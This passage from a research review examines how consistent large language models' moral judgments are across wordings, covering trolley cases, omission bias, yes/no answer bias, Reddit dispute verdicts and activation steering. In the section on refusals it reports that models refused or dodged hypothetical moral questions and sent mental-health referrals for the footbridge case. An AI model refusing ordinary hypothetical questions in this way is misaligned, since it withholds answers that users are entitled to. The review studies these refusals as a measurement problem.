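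The headline contradiction rate of up to 78% comes from the dementia scenario under deontological prompts, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Conflicts were much rarer elsewhere. In total, 9 of 36 pairs conflicted under deontological prompts, 7 of 36 under utilitarian prompts and 3 of 36 under virtue ethics prompts. Two thirds of the combinations of model, scenario and theory had no conflicts.

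Even the 78% is hard to interpret, because the three prompts pose different questions. One describes lying to the mother as a violation of a universal duty to tell the truth. Another describes telling her the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both end by asking whether the act is morally correct, but the acts are opposite and the duties conflict, and a consistent deontologist could find both duties compelling. Nokhiz and colleagues also counted small differences between answers as conflicts. In one published example, Llama first answered that the right choice depends on "motivations and consequences", and its second answer was that one must weigh honesty against harm. The paper counts this as a mismatch, though many readers would see the same hedge in both answers.

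The answers still provide information about the labels. When the prompt gave the deontological argument that the lie broke a universal duty, Llama responded with a consideration about outcomes, saying that the lie could be a justifiable act of compassion because the truth would only cause distress.

### Labels for models or labels for cases

If models could be classed as utilitarian or deontological, a utilitarian model would give utilitarian answers and justify them by outcomes in most kinds of case, and a deontological model would not. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) reports the most direct test of this on recent models. Madur gave 100 cases to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each model gave a verdict and then chose the ethical framework behind it from a list of six.

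Every model often used both main labels, utilitarian and deontological. With reasoning off or minimal, Gemini labeled about 59% of its answers utilitarian. GPT-5.5 was the most deontological of the five, at 41%, but it also labeled 30% of its answers utilitarian. DeepSeek was split almost evenly. In the trolley case with the lever, all five models approved of pulling it and labeled their answer utilitarian. They gave the same verdict on 79 of the 100 cases. Most of the cases they disagreed on, such as variants of the footbridge, torture to find a bomb, and harmless acts that break a taboo, also divide philosophers.

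So the case matters a great deal, but Gemini and GPT-5.5 differed by nearly 30 points on identical cases, which is too large a difference to dismiss. Part of it may only be a difference in how the models use the words. Turning reasoning on changed Claude's verdict in 1% of cases and its label in 9%, and in all five models the label changed more often than the verdict. Madur also points out a weakness in the agreement between models, which is that the classic cases are in textbooks and all five models were probably trained on the standard answers.

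Small changes to a case can also change which kind of consideration decides a model's answer. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a dilemma about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform to prevent harm. When the text spelled out the consequences, people's preferences shifted moderately, while some of the larger models reversed theirs completely. Adding a mention of "sleepless nights and anxiety" also produced complete reversals in models from the GPT-4 and Claude series. The simplest explanation is that these models give great weight to whatever considerations the text mentions, rather than that they are extreme utilitarians.

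Kasat and colleagues did find some consistency in the models they tested. The Kohlberg stages of the models' justifications were nearly the same across six quite different dilemmas and three types of prompt. But the stages measure how principled a justification sounds, and a model can appeal to universal principles to defend either the greater number or an individual's rights. Its justifications can therefore stay at the same stage while the moral theory behind them changes.

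"Deontological" is harder to rule out than "utilitarian" as a description of whole models. Utilitarians must accept harm as a means whenever it produces a better total outcome, and no model with a usable score on the Greatest Good Benchmark leaned toward accepting it. Deontologists can save the larger group when nobody is used as a means, insist on equal treatment when the numbers are equal, and still refuse to push a man off a bridge. Many of these models give similar answers. In an answer it labeled utilitarian, GPT-5.5 defended pulling the lever partly on the ground that the one worker is not a means in the same direct way. The pattern is also close to ordinary moral opinion, which models could have absorbed from their training text without any moral theory. Neither deontology nor absorbed opinion explains rankings of wrongs that change when two options swap places.

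## Whether the pattern survives rewording

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). They worded the question in several ways, and ChatGPT sometimes gave arguments for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Three years later, two of the same researchers reported that a newer OpenAI model almost always gave the utilitarian answer.

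### The claim of a utilitarian turn

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, an early reasoning model. The comparison drew on psychological research by Joshua Greene and others, which has linked utilitarian answers in people to deliberation and deontological ones to emotion. Each model received the same trolley prompt 1,000 times. It began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asked for a yes or no and the number of people who would die. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. In the footbridge case, GPT-4o never endorsed pushing the man, while o1-mini did so 40.1% of the time.

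Pfeffer and colleagues called this clear evidence of a shift in ethical stance. They wondered whether more logical models lean towards utilitarianism because personal rights are harder to put into practice than a count of lives. They acknowledged using only one wording per case and called for a larger research program.

### Four wordings of two cases

Himmelreich repeated the experiment in March 2026 with two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, and two others, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. (OpenAI had retired o1-mini.) He then ran each case 100 times in each of four wordings. One was the original, and one asked for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No". A third described the case instead of naming it, and the fourth asked whether the act was morally permissible. These are the percentages of yes answers:

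| Model and case | Original | Reversed order | Case described | "Permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trolley | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trolley | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini, trolley | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3, trolley | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, footbridge | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini, footbridge | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3, footbridge | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

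On the original trolley wording, GPT-4o said yes to pulling the lever in 14 of 100 responses, said no in 17, and gave no clear answer in 69. In 48 of those 69 it discussed the dilemma without choosing, and in the other 21 it refused to answer. The 14% therefore doesn't show a strong leaning against pulling the lever. Of the 31 clear answers, 45% were yes, and with so few, the model could easily have been evenly split. When the prompt described the case, all 100 answers were yes.

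Himmelreich attributes the non-answers to the advice-seeking form of the question, "Should I...?" His supplementary results suggest that this is only part of the cause, because the wording that describes the case also asks "Should I pull the lever?" and produced no refusals. Another wording named the problem and asked "Should *you* pull the lever?" GPT-4o gave a clear answer 97 times out of 100, and most of those answers (59) were no, so refusals don't explain all of the differences between wordings. The question about permissibility also isn't a pure rewording, since someone can think an act is permissible without thinking that anyone should do it.

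The models were also asked "Should I NOT pull the lever?", where yes meant leaving the lever alone, to check whether they were answering the question or just agreeing. o3-mini chose to pull the lever every time, and o3 did so in 89 runs. GPT-4o-mini answered yes in 91 runs, which contradicts its choice to pull the lever in every run of the original wording. Its trolley answers are therefore poor evidence of any moral leaning, though it doesn't simply agree with every question, since it mostly answered no about the footbridge.

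### Refusals are not verdicts

A deontologist who thinks it is wrong to kill the one person answers no. A reply such as "I'm sorry, I can't answer that" contains no judgment about pulling the lever or letting five people die.

The refusals also show signs of coming from safety training or filters. In Pfeffer and colleagues' data, o1-mini sometimes responded to the footbridge question as if it were a real crisis, recommending mental health services 28 times. It never did this for the trolley question. Pfeffer and colleagues suggest that an evasive answer may acknowledge real ambiguity. Declining to answer could then count as a moral response, but it would express doubt about a hard case rather than a prohibition on killing.

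Excluding refusals doesn't fully solve the problem. On the original footbridge wording, o3-mini refused 86 times, so its rate among clear answers is based on 14 runs, which may be unrepresentative. Reporting yes, no, unclear and refused responses separately is safest.

Doing so also changes how GPT-4o's fall from 30% to 14% yes in nine days looks. Pfeffer and colleagues had used the same prompt and model version:

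| Data | Yes | No | No clear answer | Yes among clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfeffer and colleagues | 41.5% | 30.7% | 27.8% | 57% |
| Himmelreich, March 5 | 30.3% | 20.7% | 49.0% | 59% |
| Himmelreich, March 14 | 14% | 17% | 69% | 45% |

The share of non-answers rose steeply each time. The balance between yes and no changed much less, and the last drop, from 59% to 45%, is within the margin of error because only 31 answers on March 14 were clear. These results support Himmelreich's suspicion that OpenAI changed its filters or serving software, and give little reason to think the model's moral leaning changed. He did not record the identifier that OpenAI returns for its server configuration, which might have settled whether OpenAI made such a change.

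### Does reasoning make models more utilitarian?

In the trolley case, Himmelreich found no sign that the pattern survives rewording. GPT-4o-mini, which isn't a reasoning model, answered yes as often as o3-mini, and GPT-4o matched both once the prompt described the case. The footbridge case gives the pattern some support. When the prompt described the case, o3-mini endorsed pushing in 71% of runs and o3 in 43%, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never did. But when the prompt asked whether pushing was permissible, o3's rate fell to 9% and GPT-4o-mini's rose to 92%.

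Comparing different models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in many other ways. This is true of most of the pairs in which Samway and colleagues found that reasoning models saved more lives. Madur avoided the problem by turning reasoning off and on in the same five models. Between 1% and 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. The share of answers that the models labeled utilitarian rose by about five percentage points in DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.5 and hardly changed in the others, and none of these shifts was statistically significant. But the test used light reasoning settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote an average of 33 tokens of reasoning per answer, barely two sentences, while Qwen3.5 wrote 2,639.

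*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of reasoning effort on newer models. In its 285 prompts, a person or animal is at little risk while an object is about to suffer real damage. In one, a healthy spaniel in its waterproof coat and an unframed watercolor are both out in the rain, and the model must choose which to bring under cover first. Four human raters always chose the object. GPT-5.6 Sol put the person or animal first in 31% of its answers with reasoning off, 6% at low effort and 2.5% at maximum effort. MiniMax M3's rate fell from 44% to 5%, though its low setting brought no improvement. Claude Sonnet 5's rate stayed between 7% and 8% at both settings tested.

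More reasoning usually made these models more sensitive to what was at stake, but that is much weaker than utilitarianism, since saving the watercolor doesn't require harming anyone. Reasoning can also favor fairness. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), which concerns medical decisions, models chose between patients by lottery in 81.5% of answers without extended reasoning and 88.0% with it. Most of that rise came from DeepSeek-v4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. A lottery gives patients equal chances, which is at least as much about fairness as about outcomes.

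So the evidence for a general shift toward utilitarian judgments is weak. The footbridge results leave open the narrower possibility that some reasoning models are more willing than others to accept harm as a means to an end when the prompt describes the case explicitly.

### Everyday disputes

Trolley cases are short and famous, so models may have learned the standard answers along with the standard wording. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 2,939 early-2025 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask "Am I the Asshole?" Four models gave each post one of five verdicts: the narrator was at fault, the other party was, everyone was, no one was, or there was too little information. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wasn't one of the four, then rewrote the posts in 11 ways.

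Surface edits added or removed a morally irrelevant sentence, or changed a trivial detail such as the weather. Persuasion cues added a line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Point-of-view rewrites retold the story without the forum's language. The study also varied the answer format without changing the story. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed. For comparison, the first row shows how often the models disagreed with themselves.

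| Change | All | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (three runs not all alike) | 8.3 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 |
| Surface edits | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| Persuasion cues | 10.8 | 12.1 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| Point of view | 24.3 | 17.2 | 22.8 | 27.0 | 30.2 |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8 | 21 | 13 | 27 | 30 |
| Instructions moved to system prompt | 22.5 | 39 | 11 | 19 | 21 |
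| No format, free advice | 55.0 | 47 | 53 | 51 | 69 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits change verdicts no more than ordinary randomness does. This is nearly right, but the baseline for randomness is slightly too high. The first row counts a post if any of three runs differed, whereas each edited post was run only once. By a rough calculation, a single rerun of an unedited post would depart from the usual verdict on 3% to 6% of posts, so surface edits probably have a small effect of their own. The persuasion cues do more than reword a post, because they add new information such as friends' opinions or an admission of past behavior.

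The point-of-view result is hard to interpret because both rewrites also changed the answer labels. One rewrite put the story in the third person and changed 27.3% of verdicts. The other kept the first person of the original posts and still changed 21.3%, so the move to the third person might account for little more than the six-point difference. The new labels asked who was at fault or in the wrong instead of who was the asshole. Someone can be partly at fault for a quarrel without being an asshole, so some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable answers to a slightly different question.

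Asking for the explanation first and moving the instructions to the system prompt are cleaner tests, because the story and the verdict labels stayed the same. These figures come from only 100 unedited posts per model, but the effects are too large to be chance. GPT-4.1 changed 39% of its verdicts when the same instructions moved to the system prompt, and it is hard to see any moral reason for that. The 55% figure for free advice is less reliable, because another model, GPT-4.1-mini, had to infer a verdict from each response. In a check, it matched two human raters on only 48% and 56% of answers, so the 55% must include many sorting errors. Agreement was much better on whether the narrator was to blame at all, so the main finding looks sound. Across the larger set of 1,200 original and edited posts, verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38% to 9% when nobody asked for a verdict.

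Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts in the same kind of test. Himmelreich had found that reasoning made OpenAI's models more consistent on the trolley case, but this improvement doesn't seem to carry over to disputes without a standard answer.

### Inconsistent answers are the ones that flip

If rewording changed verdicts at random, clear cases would flip as often as doubtful ones. To test this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each of 200 posts through each model 15 times and computed the entropy of the verdicts. They divided it by log 5, so 0 means the same verdict every time and 1 means an even spread over all five. Twelve runs with one verdict and three with another give about 0.31. They used the first run as the baseline for counting flips and computed the entropy from the other 14, so that one odd run could not inflate both the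 flip count and the entropy.

A rewrite was more likely to change a model's verdict on a post if the model had already given varying verdicts when asked about the original repeatedly. The chance of a change was about 15% to 25% when the entropy of those repeated verdicts was 0.05, and 35% to 55% when it was 0.4. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3 in the detailed results, although the range in the paper's abstract is 0.37 to 0.71. Both ranges show a positive correlation that is far from perfect. The chance of a change also depended on the type of verdict, as rewrites changed 54% of verdicts that no one was at fault but only 9% of verdicts that blamed the other party.

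A high flip rate on a set of hard cases is weak evidence that a model has no moral leanings, because it may have none on those cases but firm ones on others. Repeating each prompt unchanged before rewording it takes little extra work and shows which cases the model has a leaning on.

### Labels on the options

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) make the most sweeping claim, that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld". They re-examined a 2024 study in which Kazuhiro Takemoto gave several models self-driving car dilemmas and found that most of them, like people, favored humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

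Oh and Demberg found a flaw in how Takemoto had generated the cases. The option called "Case 1" spared the larger group three times as often as the smaller one, and it spared pets rather than humans and old people rather than young in about the same proportion. A model that always picked Case 1 would have appeared to hold all three preferences. Llama 2 7B had a slight bias towards Case 1. When Oh and Demberg renamed the options "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

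Four open models answered a balanced set of cases under 16 versions of the prompt, which differed in things like the labels, the order of the options and the punctuation. Llama 2 7B never gave the same answer to all 16 versions of a case. Mistral 7B did so in 0.01% of cases, Llama 3 8B in 1.3% and Llama 3.1 70B in 12.6%. The models were highly accurate when the choice was between killing pedestrians and sparing them, so the inconsistency wasn't simply a failure to understand the task.

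Agreement across 16 prompts is a strict standard, however. Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer in about a fifth of comparisons with the original prompt. If those changes had been spread randomly across cases, all 16 answers would have agreed in only about 3% of cases, so some cases must have been much steadier than others. The steadiest preferences were for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets, the same two that Takemoto had reported. Some of the changes would have appeared even if the researchers had repeated the original prompt, since the models' answers were partly random. The study gives good reason to discard conclusions about the small models and about any model tested with unbalanced options, but not to discard every earlier conclusion.

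### What holds across wordings

Newer models' verdicts change less under plain paraphrase. Madur wrote ten cases in two wordings each, and each of the five models gave both wordings the same verdict in at least nine cases, whether reasoning was on or off. Ten pairs is a small test, but Li and colleagues used 262 pairs and also found little change in how often models put the person or animal first. The rate went from 14.7% to 11.7% in DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 16.7% to 15.7% in Kimi K3, and both changes were within the margin of error. Individual answers were less steady than these averages. Even with the original wording, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave both answers at least once in four runs on 35% of prompts.

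The most robust pattern is the difference between cases. In all 16 combinations of model and wording that Himmelreich tested, models answered yes less often in the footbridge case than in the trolley case, even where the rates varied widely. GPT-4o rejected the push in at least 97 of 100 runs under every wording. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* likewise reports that ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet firmly rejected it, on the principle that people should not be used as a means to an end. The models in the study by Kasat and colleagues nearly always chose to break a rule in the trolley case and to keep one in a dilemma about a doctor. The larger models' preference for saving more lives also survives rewording, at least when nobody has to be used as a means.

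Exact rates change when a question is reworded. o3-mini's support for pushing the man could be 2% or 71% depending on the wording, and there is no reason to treat either figure as closer to its real view. Rewording also easily changes verdicts that spread the blame or blame no one, as well as small models' apparent preferences about age, fitness and gender.

None of the three views fully explains these results. The construction view predicts that answers will change a lot when the wording implies a different task, and they did when models gave advice instead of verdicts. But it doesn't easily explain why GPT-4o rejects the push however the question is worded. The thin-default and disposition views both predict this stability, so rewording alone can't distinguish between them.

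## Preference for inaction and other framing effects

One regular framing effect is omission bias, a preference for inaction that persists even when a case is reworded so that inaction leads to the opposite outcome. Detecting it requires testing each case in both wordings.

### The injured deer

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called paired framing to present two versions of a dilemma. A driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether the driver will have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer unless the driver objects, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend. Doing nothing leaves the deer suffering in the first version and ends its suffering in the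 second.

| Friend waits: have the friend kill the deer? | Friend is about to act: stop the friend? | What the pair of answers favors |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Inaction, whatever happens to the deer |
| Yes | Yes | Action, whatever happens to the deer |
| Yes | No | A quick death in both versions |
| No | Yes | No killing in both versions |

A researcher who asked only the first question would probably interpret "no" as a deontological refusal to kill, while one who asked only the second would interpret it as a utilitarian choice to end the suffering. If a model answers "no" to both, there is little support for either interpretation.

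Answering no both times isn't necessarily a mistake. Many deontologists think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone with that view might decline both to order the killing and to interfere with the friend. This defense is weaker for another example from Lee and colleagues, in which a model advises going ahead with surgery that is already scheduled but advises against arranging the same surgery for the same patient.

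### How models compare with people

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested whether models share the omission bias that psychologists documented in people decades ago. Their first study put 22 dilemmas to a representative US sample of 285 people and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not the action broke a moral rule. Respect for rules therefore can't be the whole explanation, since it would favor inaction only where acting breaks a rule.

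The group dilemmas show how omission bias can be mistaken for altruism. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. Overall, the models chose it more often than people did, but nearly all of the difference came from questions where the altruistic option was to do nothing.

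In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models had a separate tendency to answer "no" whatever "no" meant. Suppose someone is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. A model that answers "no" both to leaving the call and to staying on it has recommended both staying and leaving, so a preference for inaction can't explain its answers. The third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. People's answers to opposite questions like these differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reported that GPT-4o was an exception to the "no" tendency.

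The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of both biases. The chat version showed both strongly, but the base model and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases likely arise from fine-tuning for chatbot use. Maier put it more strongly, telling Dolan that efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users wanted had caused the biases.

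Centaur also had further training, so the comparison with it suggests that the kind of training matters, not just whether a model had any. But one family of models is a narrow basis for a general claim. Itzhak and colleagues studied other models and mostly other biases, and they traced those biases mainly to pretraining.

### Separating the word from the judgment

Models also lean toward "no" outside moral dilemmas. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree regardless of what is asked. It found that they instead leaned toward answering "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing.

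A model's "no" is hard to interpret because the word, its position among the options and the judgment it expresses usually change together. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) varied them separately in ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. The basic score compares answers to "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" A model that always answers no to both scores −1, one that always answers yes to both scores +1, and a consistent model scores 0.

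Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off scored −0.91, although some of its answers were unusable. Of that score, −0.70 was associated with the word "no" and −0.21 with the position of the options. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B, the model showed no clear tendency to affirm or reject what the question proposed, so its many "no" answers were not a sign of moral caution.

With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna had a strong tendency (+0.42) to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether approval or opposition, when the answers were labeled A and B. In the yes/no version it scored −0.08 and appeared almost perfectly consistent, probably because a bias against the word "yes" canceled out this tendency. Luna would pass a test that only swaps "approve" for "oppose" and Sonnet would fail it, although Luna has the larger bias in what it affirms.

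Huang also measured the models' leanings in two ways that avoided yes/no questions. The models rated how acceptable each course of action was, under 24 combinations of scale and wording, and separately stated a decision in their own words, which a judge model classified. The two measures mostly agreed, with a median correlation of 0.87. The answer format had the largest effects on dilemmas where a model rated the options almost equally, and almost none where it clearly favored one. This fits the earlier finding that rewriting a Reddit post mostly changes verdicts that were already unsteady. The models' leanings also carried over between quite different ways of asking, which counts against a strong form of the construction view. However, the dilemmas were well known, so the models may have seen discussions of them in training.

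### Omission bias in 218 paired cases

Thirteen moral dilemmas are too few to support many conclusions about individual models, so Lee and colleagues built a larger test, OMIT. They took 680 ambiguous scenarios from Scherrer and colleagues' dataset and had GPT-5 rewrite them as pairs like the deer case. GPT-4.1 mini then answered each pair from the standpoint of five moral theories. The researchers kept the 218 pairs for which at least one theory favored one outcome in both versions and another theory favored the opposite outcome in both.

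Each model under test had to answer yes or no to both versions, without giving reasons. For n pairs with two usable answers, the three rates are:

omission bias rate = (pairs answered no and no) / n

action bias rate = (pairs answered yes and yes) / n

frame-consistent rate = (pairs answered yes and no, in either order) / n

The three add up to 1. These are the results as percentages:

| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Frame-consistent |
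|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5 | 1.4 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |

The larger model had the lower omission rate in all three families. Lee and colleagues don't claim that larger models generally have lower rates, since the models in a family may also differ in their training.

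Omission rate alone doesn't show which model is least biased. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest omission rate, but its preferred outcome changed with the framing in 29% of the pairs, mostly because it said yes to both versions of 22.7% of them. Llama 3.1 70B's preferred outcome changed in under 16% of the pairs, even though its omission rate was higher.

Llama 3.1 70B's answers usually reflected a preference about the outcome, while Gemma 3 12B's mostly reflected a tendency to answer "no". A comparison with a weighted coin shows the difference. Gemma answered "no" to about 77% of all the questions. A coin that landed on "no" that often would be frame-consistent on 35% of pairs, and Gemma was frame-consistent on 44%. Llama answered "no" about 53% of the time. A coin with that weighting would be frame-consistent on 50% of pairs, and Llama was frame-consistent on 84%.

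That comparison also points to a weakness in OMIT. "No" is the answer for inaction in both versions of every pair, so the test can't separate a preference for inaction from a tendency to answer "no". A third question, such as whether the driver will let the friend go ahead, would help, because a model that favors inaction should answer "yes" to it. Cheung and colleagues found both tendencies in their models, so some of the omission bias in the table may be a bias toward answering "no".

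The rates also come from unusually hard cases. The eight models had an average omission rate of 30% on the selected pairs and about 12% on a random sample of the pairs that Lee and colleagues left out. Five other models had omission rates between 6.0% (GPT-4o) and 25.2% (GLM-4.6) on the selected pairs, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 17.9%. None of the 13 models is among the strongest of late 2026.

### Four prompts meant to reduce the bias

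If omission bias were a shallow default, a sentence or two of instruction might remove it. Lee and colleagues tried four prompts on the same eight models. One asked the model to think step by step before answering. Another had it state a general moral principle first, without using the words "yes" or "no", and then apply the principle to the question. A third had it give a tentative answer, make the best case for the opposite answer and then decide. The last had it give a tentative answer, imagine the same situation with the default reversed, and then answer the original question. These are the averages, again as percentages:

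| Prompt | Omission bias | Action bias | Frame-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 30.0 | 6.2 | 63.7 |
| Think step by step | 14.0 | 14.3 | 71.7 |
| State a principle first | 20.7 | 11.1 | 68.2 |
| Argue against the first answer | 40.4 | 5.3 | 54.3 |
| Imagine the reversed case | 56.7 | 1.3 | 42.0 |

Llama 3.1 8B skews the average for stating a principle first. The prompt raised that model's omission rate from 49% to 90%. Without Llama 3.1 8B, the average is 11%, about the same as for thinking step by step.

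Prompting models to imagine the reversed case raised the omission rate in all eight, from 6% to 68% in Gemini 2.0 Flash. This is surprising, because comparing the two cases should expose the bias. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model tends to choose inaction when it has to commit to an answer early, and then uses its later reasoning to justify that choice. Both prompts that worsened the bias required a tentative answer first, which fits the explanation, but they differed in other ways too. Removing the tentative answer from the reversed-case prompt would test the explanation better.

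The two helpful prompts partly replaced one bias with another. Thinking step by step cut Gemma 3 27B's omission rate by 26 points but raised its frame-consistent rate by only 7, because most of the answers that changed became yes to both versions. Stating a principle first cut Llama 3.1 70B's omission rate to 1.4%, but its action bias rose from 4.6% to 19.4% and its frame-consistent rate fell from 84% to 79%.

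Lee and colleagues think principles help because the same principle should lead to opposite answers in the two versions. To check, they read the step-by-step reasoning for 517 pairs that models had answered "no" both times when answering directly. With reasoning, the answers became consistent in 270 pairs, stayed "no" both times in 174, and switched to "yes" both times in 73. Language about principles or duties appeared in 61% of the consistent pairs, 45% of the pairs with two "no" answers, and 62% of the pairs with two "yes" answers. Such language was more common when models moved away from two "no" answers, but about equally common whether they became consistent or took on the opposite bias.

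### Details that change a judgment

The two versions of the deer case differ only in what happens by default. Other changes to a case add details that could reasonably matter, and models also respond systematically to these. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, the only way to save a group of hostages from a gang is to kill its leader. A consequentialist variation adds that the killing could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. An emotional one mentions the hostages' terrified screams, and a relational one makes the hostages "your family".

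The measure is the probability that a model chooses to break the rule in the varied case, minus that probability in the original case. Both probabilities are averages over ten repetitions of each of Scherrer and colleagues' six question forms, so the measure largely excludes the wording effects that change answers to the trolley case. Nearly all the models moved toward breaking the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that rarely broke rules in the original cases moved about as far as the others. Turning reasoning on for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B changed the size of the shifts by at most 1.5 points, except that Qwen3-8B's shift in response to consequences fell from 17.5 to 11.6 points.

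These shifts may be reasonable, since many people think they owe more to their families than to strangers, and the added clause about further crimes is new information. Their shared direction is good evidence of a regular response to context. But all three kinds of detail were meant to favor breaking the rule, and the study didn't compare them with irrelevant additions of the same length, so it doesn't show how much of the response is due to the moral content.

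A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts in the same direction. Relational details moved people most (12 points), followed by emotional (11) and consequentialist (8) ones. The margins of error on these figures overlap heavily, so the order is uncertain. Participants were also told to follow their first intuition. Most models moved most for consequentialist details, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to emotional and relational ones. People and models differed more sharply in cases with an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians are in danger, where the added details moved people a great deal but barely moved the models.

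A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas did not reliably predict its agreement with them on what should change a judgment. GPT-4o mini matched the human majority or shared its uncertainty on 65% of the 20 originals, the highest rate of any model. OpenHermes 2.5, a small model built on Mistral 7B, did so on only 35%, but its judgments shifted more like people's than GPT-4o mini's did in response to consequentialist and emotional details. With only 20 dilemmas, the correlations between model and human shifts are rough estimates.

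### Can steering adjust the response?

The same study tried to control these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B by activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activity while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. To find the direction for, say, emotional details, the researchers recorded the activity at one layer for each original case and its emotional variation, and subtracted the first from the second. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to cases where the detail had moved the model further toward breaking the rule. Then they added the resulting direction s to the activity h:

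h′ = h + α·s

and rescaled the result to its original length. A positive α should strengthen the effect of the detail and a negative α should weaken it.

On 32 held-out cases, steering moved the model's choices in the intended direction for all three kinds of detail. At the strongest positive setting, it amplified the shifts more than a system prompt did. A system prompt was better at suppressing the effect of consequences, but not the effects of the other two kinds of detail. Average scores on general tests fell by only 1 to 3 points, but some individual scores fell further. For example, accuracy on common-sense moral judgments fell from 71% to 59% at the strongest setting for suppressing emotional details.

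It is less clear that steering adjusts sensitivity to context, because the direction also changes answers to the original cases, which contain no added detail. The study fitted a line to each set of results. For consequentialist details, the change in rule-breaking, in percentage points from the unsteered original, was:

varied case: 8.9 + 2.2α

original case: −0.6 + 2.5α

The gap between the two cases is 9.5 − 0.3α, which is 9.5 points without steering and 11 points at α = −5, the strongest suppression setting. The gaps for emotional and relational details also barely change. If a developer left the steering on for every prompt, the model would break rules less often, but an added detail would still shift its answers about as much as before.

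## How social pressure and assigned characters change judgments

People often press a model for an answer without giving it new facts about the case or naming a moral theory. They say which option they prefer, cite a survey, or ask the model to play a character. The one-line persuasion cues that van Nuenen and Sachdeva added to Reddit disputes changed about 11% of verdicts, but that figure includes both verdicts that followed the cue and verdicts that went against it. A pair of opposite cues is needed to separate the two.

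### One baseline and two opposite cues

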